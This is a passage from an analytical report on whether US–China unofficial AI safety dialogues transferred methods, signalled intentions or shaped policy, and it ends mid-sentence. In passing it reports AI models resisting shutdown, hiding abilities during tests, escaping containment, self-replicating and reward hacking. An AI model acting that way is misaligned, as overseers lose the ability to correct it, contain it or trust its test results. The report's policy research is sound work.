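Several people worked on both this framework and the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Oskar Galeev, an author of the framework, was one of the three lead writers of the Consensus. Stephen Casper of Harvard was another, and he gave feedback on the framework. Kwan Yee Ng, who helped coordinate the writing of the Consensus, also gave feedback. Z.AI's chief executive signed the IDAIS statement from Beijing, and its chief scientist signed the one from Venice.

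Tse and colleagues also thank the participants in two workshops on open-weight models, one at a conference in Paris and one in Shanghai. Concordia AI co-hosted the Shanghai workshop with FAR.AI, which had run the first IDAIS session. Tse and colleagues cite the Singapore Consensus as one of three major reports that stress the urgency of the problem.

Both texts also describe filtering training data as one of the best defences available and recommend that developers try to misuse their own models before release. But Tse and colleagues cite publicly available research papers for these techniques.

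The meetings therefore probably helped the writers choose among published methods and adapt them to open-weight release, but there is no sign that they supplied any unpublished method. Even this help is only moderately certain, because Galeev and Casper would have brought much the same views to both documents without the Singapore exchange.

### A joint paper without a method

Scientists from both countries also wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors included all four founders of IDAIS and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. A first version went online in October 2023, within days of the Ditchley session. Both the paper and the Ditchley statement call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

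A paper with so many authors must have been in preparation before the scientists reached Ditchley, so it probably did not originate in the session there. The same people were probably developing the same proposals in two places. The paper sets priorities for research and regulation but does not explain how to make a system safer, so there is no transfer of a method to trace. It does show that Chinese and American scientists can write and publish together under their own names.

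| | Fudan tests | Shanghai red and yellow lines | Open-weight framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a meeting come first? | Yes, IDAIS-Beijing | Yes, IDAIS-Beijing and IDAIS-Venice | Yes, Singapore and two workshops |
| Do the researchers name it as a source? | No. They credit OpenAI and Google for the method | Yes, for the red lines | Yes |
| Did the same people take part? | Only later | Only later, as far as the record shows | Yes |
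| Was the method already public? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Publication carried the method | IDAIS supplied an idea, and American papers supplied the tests | Meetings helped to select and adapt published methods |
| Confidence | High | High for the idea, low for any effect of the conversations themselves | Moderate |

In the two earlier cases, people from the institutions joined the dialogues after they had done the work. Organisers invite people who already work on safety, so participants would do more safety research than their colleagues even if the meetings had no effect. Finding the same names on papers and participant lists is therefore weak evidence that the meetings influenced the research.

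### Methods that travel west

In these three cases, Chinese researchers drew on Western or joint sources. It is harder to find a Chinese safety method that American laboratories have adopted. Chinese techniques have spread through publication in other areas of AI. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with greatly advancing deep learning. However, that work improved capability rather than safety, and the team worked for an American company.

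Chinese safety work is at least available to American researchers. They can use the Fudan scaffold, and 63 NeurIPS papers with American authors involved a Chinese model. Concordia AI also publishes an English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which in October 2026 covered how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, where a model scores well on its training measure without doing the intended task. Reading about a technique doesn't mean adopting it, and American companies seldom explain where their safety practices come from. The lack of known cases of adoption may reflect their secrecy as much as a lack of influence.

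### Seminars and joint work

If the dialogues had led to joint research, signs of it might appear in the smaller visits that have grown up around them. In March 2026 Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum led a delegation to Tsinghua University's College of AI, which held a seminar on key safety issues with Andrew Yao and other experts. The university mentions no experiment, dataset or staff exchange in its short account of the visit.

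The forum's researchers also met Chinese scholars at Fudan on 10 March. They compared the two countries' rules for advanced AI and discussed international coordination, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 student prize essay. Because the meeting was about governance, it was unlikely to produce a training technique.

Yaqi Li's essay argues that research cooperation between the two countries has intensified, so Li had every reason to list its best results. The essay lists the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, the IDAIS statements, the Singapore Consensus, and reports that Concordia AI produced with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. All of these are texts, and Li does not mention a joint experiment, a shared test or a visiting post that began in a dialogue.

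The five IDAIS statements and Tsinghua's account of the seminar don't mention joint work either. These are only a few of the places where it might appear, and a thorough search would compare what the participants published before and after each session.

Even the research on cooperation has been one-sided. The paper by Bucknall and colleagues on what rivals could safely share has 22 authors, including Bengio and two Safe AI Forum staff members, and none lists a Chinese institution.

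### What a meeting adds to papers and conferences

A private dialogue is a very small part of the contact between the two research communities. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua was the most common affiliation on accepted papers, according to KrASIA. An IDAIS session brings together a few dozen people. Without any dialogues, Fudan would still have had the OpenAI and DeepMind reports, and Shanghai AI Laboratory would still have had Anthropic's policy and the American tests.

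A meeting can draw attention to particular topics. Researchers submitted 21,575 papers to NeurIPS in 2025, far more than any laboratory could read. When eminent scientists from both countries agree on five red lines, or rank data filtering above other defences, they show others what to look at. This effect has the best evidence, since Yang and colleagues took their red lines from IDAIS and cited it. It does not depend on attending the meeting, however, because anyone can read the finished text.

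Meetings also introduce people to each other. This probably matters less for the senior participants at IDAIS, who have other ways of meeting, than for younger researchers who run experiments. The open-weight framework is the most promising example. An American academic reviewed the work of a Chinese organisation whose staff had drafted the Singapore Consensus with him. It is unclear whether they met through the exchange or joined it because they already knew each other.

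The meetings could help most by passing on practices that laboratories don't publish. A laboratory's paper may leave out its prompts, how its scaffold handled errors or which approaches failed. These details can determine whether a model passes a test, and Pan and colleagues found that the companies' reports lacked details of this kind. But companies guard them closely, and Guest and colleagues suggested that organisers might keep such technical specifics out of the discussion.

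None of this rules out private transfers, because the sessions are closed. An engineer who heard in Singapore that a certain test gives misleading results could stop using it without any outsider knowing. The lack of evidence is therefore a weaker sign that nothing was transferred than it would be for an open conference.

How much we can infer from the lack of a public record depends on the size of the transfer. A useful hint leaves no trace, so the record is almost no help in judging whether hints were passed on. Months of joint experiments would usually produce a paper, a dataset, some code or at least an acknowledgement. Chinese organisations are willing to give acknowledgements, as Tse and colleagues did when they thanked two workshops and six reviewers by name. If the dialogues had led to sustained technical work between American and Chinese laboratories, some sign of it would probably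 have appeared in the three years since Ditchley.

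## What does a jointly signed statement tell the other side?

A joint statement can change what one government believes about another even if it describes no technical methods. An American official who assumes that nobody near power in Beijing worries about losing control of AI has reason to reconsider when well-connected Chinese scientists sign a warning about it. How much to reconsider depends on whether those scientists would have signed even if their government did not care. By that test, the IDAIS statements are modest evidence about Beijing's views and weaker evidence about Washington's, because the US government does not decide what American scientists sign.

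### When a signature is evidence

A message is informative only if an insincere sender would be less likely to send it than a sincere one. In an example with invented numbers, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival government takes loss of control seriously. A serious government would let its scientists sign a warning with probability 0.9. An unserious one would do so with probability 0.3, perhaps because it wants to look responsible. If the scientists sign, the observer should raise the 30% estimate to about 56%.

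Out of 100 such governments, 30 would be serious, and 27 of those would allow the signature. Of the 70 unserious ones, 21 would also allow it. An observer who sees a signature should therefore raise the probability that the government is serious from 30% to about 56%, since 27 of the 48 governments that allow it are serious. After a refusal, the probability should fall to about 6%, since only 3 of the 52 that refuse are serious.

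The result changes a great deal with the behaviour of the unserious government:

| Chance that an unserious government allows the signature | Observer's belief after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 30% (no change) |

A government worried about AI risks would probably let its scientists sign a joint statement. Much of the disagreement about the dialogues is over how often an unworried government would do the same, which outsiders can only guess.

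### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who describes a situation to a receiver, whose response affects them both. In this model, the sender reveals a rough range rather than the exact value, and the receiver learns more when the two want similar things.

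Suppose a scientist knows how dangerous a new AI ability is on a scale from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely beforehand. The scientist always wants the reader on the other side to react one point more strongly than the danger warrants. Exact figures would not be credible, because the scientist would add a point and the reader would learn to subtract it. But the scientist can honestly say "low" for anything below 3 and "high" for anything above. The reader then responds at the middle of the reported range, 1.5 or 6.5. When the danger is exactly 3, the scientist wants a response of 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so the scientist gains nothing by misreporting a danger above or below 3. If the scientist wanted a response at least 2.5 points too strong, the reader could not rely even on "low" and "high".

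Rivals can believe each other on some subjects and not on others. R. David Edelman told Brookings that its dialogue with Tsinghua rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust, and that both countries worry about criminals and terrorists getting dangerous AI. The London statement on such attackers is therefore easier to believe than a call for a rival to slow down, which would help the caller whether or not the danger was real.

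Joint signing also has a drawback. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a result that several experts can together reveal everything they know when a question has several dimensions, but never when it has only one. A reader who gets the experts' views separately can compare their slants. In a joint statement the signatories have already merged their views, so the reader cannot see who pressed for which sentence.

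If a sender has strong reasons to bluff, talk may convey nothing. The usual remedy is a costly signal, which a sincere sender is willing to send and an insincere one probably is not, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie hands by making a commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

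Fearon wrote about threats and commitments in general. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that costly signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd predicted.

Real politicians also respond to costly signals, but not all in the same way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's kinds of signal changed how determined the members judged a country to be. How credible they found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. A hawk and a dove in Washington may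 likewise learn different amounts from the same IDAIS statement.

### What it costs to sign

An IDAIS statement is almost pure cheap talk for governments. No government signs it or pays for it, and no leader faces angry voters for ignoring it. Officials tolerate Track II meetings because they are deniable, but that deniability also keeps the statements from binding anyone.

Scientists who take part run some risk. Guest and colleagues warn that critics may accuse American participants of dealing with an adversary, which could damage their careers, and that officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission. This happened to some scientists at the Pugwash Conferences during the Cold War, and the Johnson administration avoided association with Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of consorting with communist stooges. A researcher who thought the danger from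 AI was remote would have little reason to accept such a risk. But the risk is small for a Turing Award winner near the end of a career, and signing may add to their standing. A signature from an AI developer's employee is better evidence of concern, because that person is asking governments to regulate their own employer.

Chinese scientists may need official permission to attend dialogues abroad. 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, relays a Bloomberg report that China has long restricted foreign travel by university researchers and now requires leading AI specialists at private companies to seek approval. The restrictions at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek began in early 2026, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg's reporting. In September the government also gave itself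 the power to stop people from leaving if it considers them a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

When a prominent Chinese scientist attended the London session in April 2026, someone in the Chinese state had probably agreed to it. A government that fears losing its secrets takes a small risk each time it lets such a person go, and that risk makes its consent a slightly more credible signal. But consent does not prove concern about AI, since a government might also send people to find out what the other side knows. Sessions in Beijing and Shanghai are weaker evidence of official consent, because the Chinese participants did not have to leave the country.

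### Whose views a signature reveals

A jointly signed statement can reveal more about the Chinese government's position than about the American government's. Some Chinese signatories are close enough to the state that an American reader can infer roughly what Beijing will tolerate. American professors don't need anyone's clearance to sign, so a Chinese reader learns what they think but very little about the White House's position. The same applies to staff of American AI companies, whose motives may differ from their home government's, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

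Chinese readers may overlook this difference. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power. Readers who make that link could take a signature from a scientist at an American company as a hint of official policy, and they would usually be wrong.

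### Does a fifth statement add anything?

A second signature is weaker evidence than the first, because a government that has allowed one session will probably allow the next whatever it thinks about AI. Suppose it does so with probability 0.95 if it is serious and 0.8 if it is not. In the worked example, the second signature then raises the observer's probability that the government is serious from 56% to only 60%. If each signature were an independent decision, it would rise to 79%.

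Repetition is more useful for keeping the evidence up to date. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, give two reasons why a signal may become outdated. The people in charge can change, or change their minds, and a country may behave differently once AI has given it far more power than its rivals. Suppose that over two years a serious government has a 20% chance of becoming unserious, and an unserious one has a 5% chance of becoming serious. The observer's estimate of the chance that the government is serious would then fall from 56% to 47%, and a new signature would reverse some of that decline.

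A regular series also makes absence noticeable. Nobody would have drawn conclusions if Chinese scientists had skipped a single meeting in 2023, but if they stopped signing after five sessions, foreign observers would want to know why. Observers should not read too much into one unproductive meeting, though. Ryan Hass of Brookings says progress in its Track II dialogue has been "very jagged", with some rounds that seem to achieve nothing.

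### Knowing that the other side knows

A public statement has an advantage over a private briefing with the same content because it creates what game theorists call common knowledge. Both sides know what the statement says, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

In a simple game, two governments each decide whether to delay a risky AI model or race ahead. If both delay, each gains 4. If both race, each gains 1. If only one delays, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. Delaying is then the better choice for a government only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to delay.

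Both governments might take the danger seriously and still race. Suppose Washington secretly learns that Beijing is worried. Beijing doesn't know that Washington has learned this, so it still expects Washington to race, and it races too. Washington can foresee this, so it has no reason to delay. More secret messages would not fully solve the problem, because whoever sends the last one cannot be sure it arrived. If both governments openly receive the same statement, each can work out what the other has learned.

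Guest and colleagues argue that dialogues should publish their conclusions because each country might otherwise hold back on safety, expecting the other not to reciprocate. Matt Sheehan raises a similar fear in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), writing that without visibility, leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). He argues that engagement can weaken dangerous race dynamics by showing each country which safety practices the other uses or neglects.

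Publishing a statement does not by itself create common knowledge among leaders, who may never read it. Presenting it to officials in person, as the scientists did in Beijing, works better because the foreign participants then know that the officials received it. The errors in the Chinese translations undermine this common knowledge because readers of the two versions learn slightly different things.

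Official statements can also overshadow those of scientists. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. China's foreign ministry responded by warning of "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", while Xi Jinping said during his Washington visit that AI must stay under human control, according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). These remarks are not binding either, but they come from people who can act on them. The ministry's reply is weak evidence that Beijing dismisses the danger, because Amodei had also urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

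### Reasons to discount the signatures

Organisers have reason to invite people who already agree with them, and Guest and colleagues advise them to look for participants who want to solve the problem and will engage constructively. The same people could therefore sign a statement whether most Chinese researchers shared the concern or almost none did. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that for many in China, warnings of AI doom feel remote and distinctly Western. Readers therefore have good reason not to treat an IDAIS statement as a survey of Chinese researchers. But a few scientists of Andrew Yao's standing are enough to disprove the claim that nobody senior in China is worried, and an organiser's choice of guests does not explain why the state let them take part.

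Chinese participants' ties to the state also make it hard to know whether they speak for themselves, as Guest and colleagues accept. State influence makes a signature worse evidence of a scientist's private opinion but better evidence of what the government will accept. Research is a better guide to a scientist's own beliefs. The Fudan team's self-replication tests were a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, and people who thought the risk imaginary would be unlikely to run them.

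A joint statement may contain only what nobody disputes, in which case a government that isn't serious about AI safety would allow it as readily as one that is. The Chinese word *anquan* makes such wording easier to agree on because it means both safety and security, so a scientist can use it for keeping AI under human control while an official uses it for keeping society under the Party's control. There is some evidence that the Venice statement was softened. The version Noema printed kept the one-third funding target from the earlier sessions, but the text on the organisers' website lacks it. If Noema printed an earlier draft, someone removed the target. Even so, the statement proposed independent audits, which a government hostile to outside scrutiny would have had reason to oppose.

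Friendly statements could also give a rival false reassurance. Channing Lee of SCSP, an American think tank, writes that China's frontier-risk community appears to have far less authority than its security and industrial bureaucracies. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six kinds of AI risk, starting with hostile forces using fabricated video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership and tighter control of data, not slower development. An American who took the IDAIS signatories to speak for the Chinese state would badly misjudge it. A signature is partial evidence and should be weighed alongside what officials say and do. Ignoring the scientists altogether would be the opposite error, leading each side to assume that the other is reckless and to race because of it.

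Some people value talks for the intelligence they provide. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said dialogue lets Americans see where China is going with AI and understand its vulnerabilities, and that she spoke of how to exploit them. Chu was talking about official dialogue, but either government could have the same motive for allowing private meetings. If that motive doubled the chance that an unserious government let its scientists sign, from 0.3 to 0.6, a signature would raise the observer's belief that the government is serious only to 39%. But some of what each side learns this way is what it needs to know. A visitor who discovers that the other country tests its models for dangerous abilities has gathered intelligence and also found a reason to worry less.

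Each side also suspects that safety talk is a trick to slow it down. Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. The suspicion is reasonable, because a government that wanted to slow its rival would gladly let its scientists sign a call for restraint. But the scientists propose the same rules for both countries, so a Chinese signatory who calls for independent audits is asking for them at Alibaba as well as at OpenAI.

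## Have governments and companies acted on what the scientists agreed?

Governments and companies have taken several steps that match the scientists' recommendations, but outsiders can trace few of those steps to the dialogues. The clearest link is in China, where IDAIS signatories help lead the national AI safety institute. In the West, officials and companies mostly acted before the scientists made their recommendations. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of AI incidents, which the IDAIS scientists had proposed in Venice two years earlier. New AI models and a summer of security failures explain the agreement's timing better than the dialogues do, though the dialogues may have influenced its contents.

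### How experts influence governments

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard theory, that governments facing a problem they do not understand turn to an "epistemic community". He defined this as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy aims. Haas had earlier studied an international plan to clean up the Mediterranean, and found that countries did the most where ecologists had gained positions inside the government.

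The IDAIS scientists only partly fit this definition. They agree on the dangers and on much of what governments should do, but they have no shared test for whether an AI system has crossed one of their red lines.

Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, used the same theory in 1992 to explain nuclear arms control. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists worked out why two rivals might both be safer if they limited certain weapons. Some of these experts advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and American scientists argued the case to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and elsewhere. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Adler's history suggests that expert ideas need a sponsor in power and that even successful ones can take more than a decade to become policy, whereas IDAIS is three years old.

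AI may also be harder to negotiate over. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings event in October 2026 that arms control was not yet a suitable model for AI. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

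Scientists can reach officials by advising them, briefing them after a meeting, or publishing wording that officials later borrow. The Chinese participants are better placed to advise. Xue Lan has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance, and Fu Ying was a vice foreign minister. The IDAIS scientists twice presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, whereas no US government agency sent anyone to the 2026 Singapore exchange.

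Experts can also keep an idea ready until leaders want it. John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the policy agenda in Washington, found that specialists may work on a proposal for years before a crisis or a change of leadership opens a "policy window". An expert meeting can therefore matter even if nobody acts on it at the time, but its influence is then hard to separate from that of the crisis or the new leadership.

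A link between the dialogues and a government or company action counts as documented here if officials or companies name the dialogues as a source, or if the same people worked on both. Similar wording is weaker evidence, because scientists and officials read the same research and react to the same events.

### What China has adopted

Chinese officials expressed worry about losing control of AI before the dialogues began. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who later signed the Ditchley statement, warned the Council that month that AI could cause human extinction. Both speeches appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American non-profit that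 wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI collected statements that show China's willingness to cooperate, so the memo is a better guide to what Chinese officials have said than to their priorities.

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, the last day of the Ditchley session. The initiative supports an international institution to govern AI under the United Nations. The session cannot have inspired it, since officials must have written it before the scientists met.

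The AI Safety Governance Framework is a more promising place to look for the scientists' influence. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued three versions, the first in September 2024, six months after the IDAIS session in Beijing. That version warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with people for control. Self-replication and power seeking were also on the list of red lines that the scientists had presented to senior officials. But the framework describes itself as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, and researchers had written about both dangers for years.

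The second version, in September 2025, gave more space to loss of control and to open-source models. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026 and went further. According to MIRI, TC260 wrote that AI had shown a trend towards "recursive self-improvement" and that its development might exceed human anticipation and control. It listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models, and described industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests and broke out of containment.

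The IDAIS scientists discussed these dangers in Beijing and Shanghai, but TC260 drew on industry reports, which its staff could read without attending a dialogue. The scientists may have helped make the subject respectable in Beijing, but the framework's wording alone cannot show that they did. The evidence is stronger for Shanghai AI Laboratory, which credited IDAIS for the red lines in its own work.

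China's AI safety institute has a closer connection to the dialogues. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and state think tanks. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, all of whom had signed IDAIS statements. Five months before the launch, the scientists had met in Venice and asked states to fund AI safety institutes and cooperate through them. Some of China's top AI thinkers built the institute themselves, according to the title of a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, which MIRI cites. Guest helped run the dialogues, so he has inside knowledge but may also be inclined to see their influence.

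Members of the expert network gained an institution with official standing, which Haas considered the most effective route. This does not prove that the dialogues led to the institute. Britain and the United States had announced safety institutes in November 2023, and a year later a group of countries launched a network of such bodies without China. The Chinese government therefore had its own reason to want a counterpart, and the three scientists were obvious choices to lead it whether or not they had attended the dialogues at Ditchley or in Beijing.

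In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data, be more open about their models and support research on advanced risks. IDAIS had recommended several of these steps, but the commitments were closer to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from around the world had signed at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. Wei Kai, who heads the academy's AI institute, signed an IDAIS statement only in July 2025, after the Chinese companies had made their commitments.

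A link is more plausible for Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, which was the only Chinese company among the original 16 to make safety commitments at Seoul. Its chief executive had signed the red lines in Beijing two months before, and that session may have encouraged the company to make the commitments. But a company already interested in safety, or in foreign customers, would also have been likely to do both.

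### Western governments and companies moved first

A government policy can match what the scientists recommended without having come from them. On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the US government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The next day, the Ditchley scientists called for the registration of large models. Officials had been drafting the order for months, so the scientists cannot have been its source. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

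The Trump administration has since set up a pre-release review of advanced models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes the review as "voluntary" in name but forceful in practice. The London signatories had similarly asked for a level of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. The administration has not credited them, and it had its own security reasons for the review. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed that everything in the government's work with the companies was voluntary, whereas the scientists wanted legally binding rules.

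Western companies' safety frameworks also came before the recommendations they resemble. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, a month before Ditchley. OpenAI published its framework that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. DeepMind's framework used early-warning tests to detect when a model was approaching a dangerous level of ability. Four months later, in Venice, the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds for the same purpose. The scientists probably took these ideas from the companies, or both took them from the same researchers. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and could have described his employer's policy to the others.

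The dialogues may still have introduced such practices to people who had not considered them. A Chinese official, for example, might have first heard of early-warning thresholds from an IDAIS text, even though the scientists did not invent the idea. It is less plausible that the dialogues changed what leading American developers do.

### Official talks before 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to pursue talks on AI. During Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China the following April, their officials agreed to hold a meeting, according to Trivium China's *Talking about talking about AI safety* (2024). The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Before it, a senior American official said that Washington wanted to focus on how the two sides "define risk and safety", as Dou reported in The Washington Post.

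The mismatched delegations also wanted different things. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans came to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese came to get export controls lifted. The IDAIS scientists had agreed on their red lines in Beijing two months earlier, but this did not give the officials a common agenda.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. IDAIS deserves little credit, because none of its earlier statements included this commitment. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security is more likely to have contributed. But the United States had stated a similar policy for its own arsenal in 2022, and neither president needed an expert to explain the danger of leaving that decision to AI.

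The two governments did not hold official AI talks again until September 2026, though some Chinese experts had pressed for them to resume. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to restart, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, published a critique of the "AI race" narrative two days before President Trump's summit in Beijing in May. The newsletter says such views are not official policy but help to shape the debate in China.

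### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said the "two A.I. superpowers" would write a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Four weeks earlier, the IDAIS scientists had issued their London statement, which was also about non-state attackers. The summit produced no schedule, working group or signed text on AI, according to The Next Web, and the two governments did not say what their proposed "guardrails" would cover.

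American opinion was divided, though not along party lines. Semafor found that even supporters of the talks were wary of trusting China, while sceptics feared that a dialogue could backfire.

The public positions of the United States and China moved further apart over the summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was a briefing paper for a private dialogue on 23 July. Six days before that dialogue, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for a global framework based on consensus. Trump rejected calls to slow the development of advanced AI and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese state media accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. That September, American agencies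 accused Chinese firms of copying American models.

The dispute was partly about who should make the rules. China wanted the central role to go to the United Nations, where it can find allies among poorer countries. The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements with companies and direct talks with Beijing. Two governments can disagree about all of this and still want a hotline for emergencies in which an AI system escapes human control.

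On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs, in New York. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they signed no formal AI agreement. Each government issued its own account.

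The two accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, but they differ most visibly on the name. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Bessent used "SI" simply as another word for AI, which suggests that the Americans did not want to discuss only the most powerful systems.

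Bessent said future talks might cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). These topics are close to those in the Shanghai and London statements.

### Shenzhen and after

Bessent made his most ambitious promise on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own Track II dialogue. He said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives extracts from the speech. If officials do this in any detail, Track I talks could transfer testing methods between the two countries, which the five IDAIS statements never did.

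A week after the speech, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The scientists' proposals for incident reporting had left similar gaps.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails but does not describe them.

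The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. He described the agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Either version would go beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024, but the second would leave room for autonomous weapons in smaller operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

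The dialogue's next session was due in November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place, unless they counted the Shenzhen summit as that session. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Gilad Abiri (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, a question the Ditchley scientists had proposed an answer to three years earlier.

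### What the unofficial talks contributed

Officials have given the dialogues little public credit. In their reported remarks on the new talks, Bessent and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited shared risks and the presidents' agreement rather than the dialogues. This is weak evidence that the dialogues had little influence, because officials who take an idea from a deniable private meeting may prefer not to say so.

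R. David Edelman has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for seven years. In the Brookings interview where he described that deniability, he and Ryan Hass discussed both countries' concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bessent named the same two dangers in September. Edelman's account makes it plausible that years of private talks had shown officials where the two sides might agree, but as a long-standing participant he is not a neutral judge of how useful the talks have been.

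A better clue comes from China. After the New York talks, Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre told Lim and Kok that the incident channel would need designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. The social media account Yuyuan Tantian later interviewed leading participants in the Track II talks and someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. It listed three subjects for the November session:

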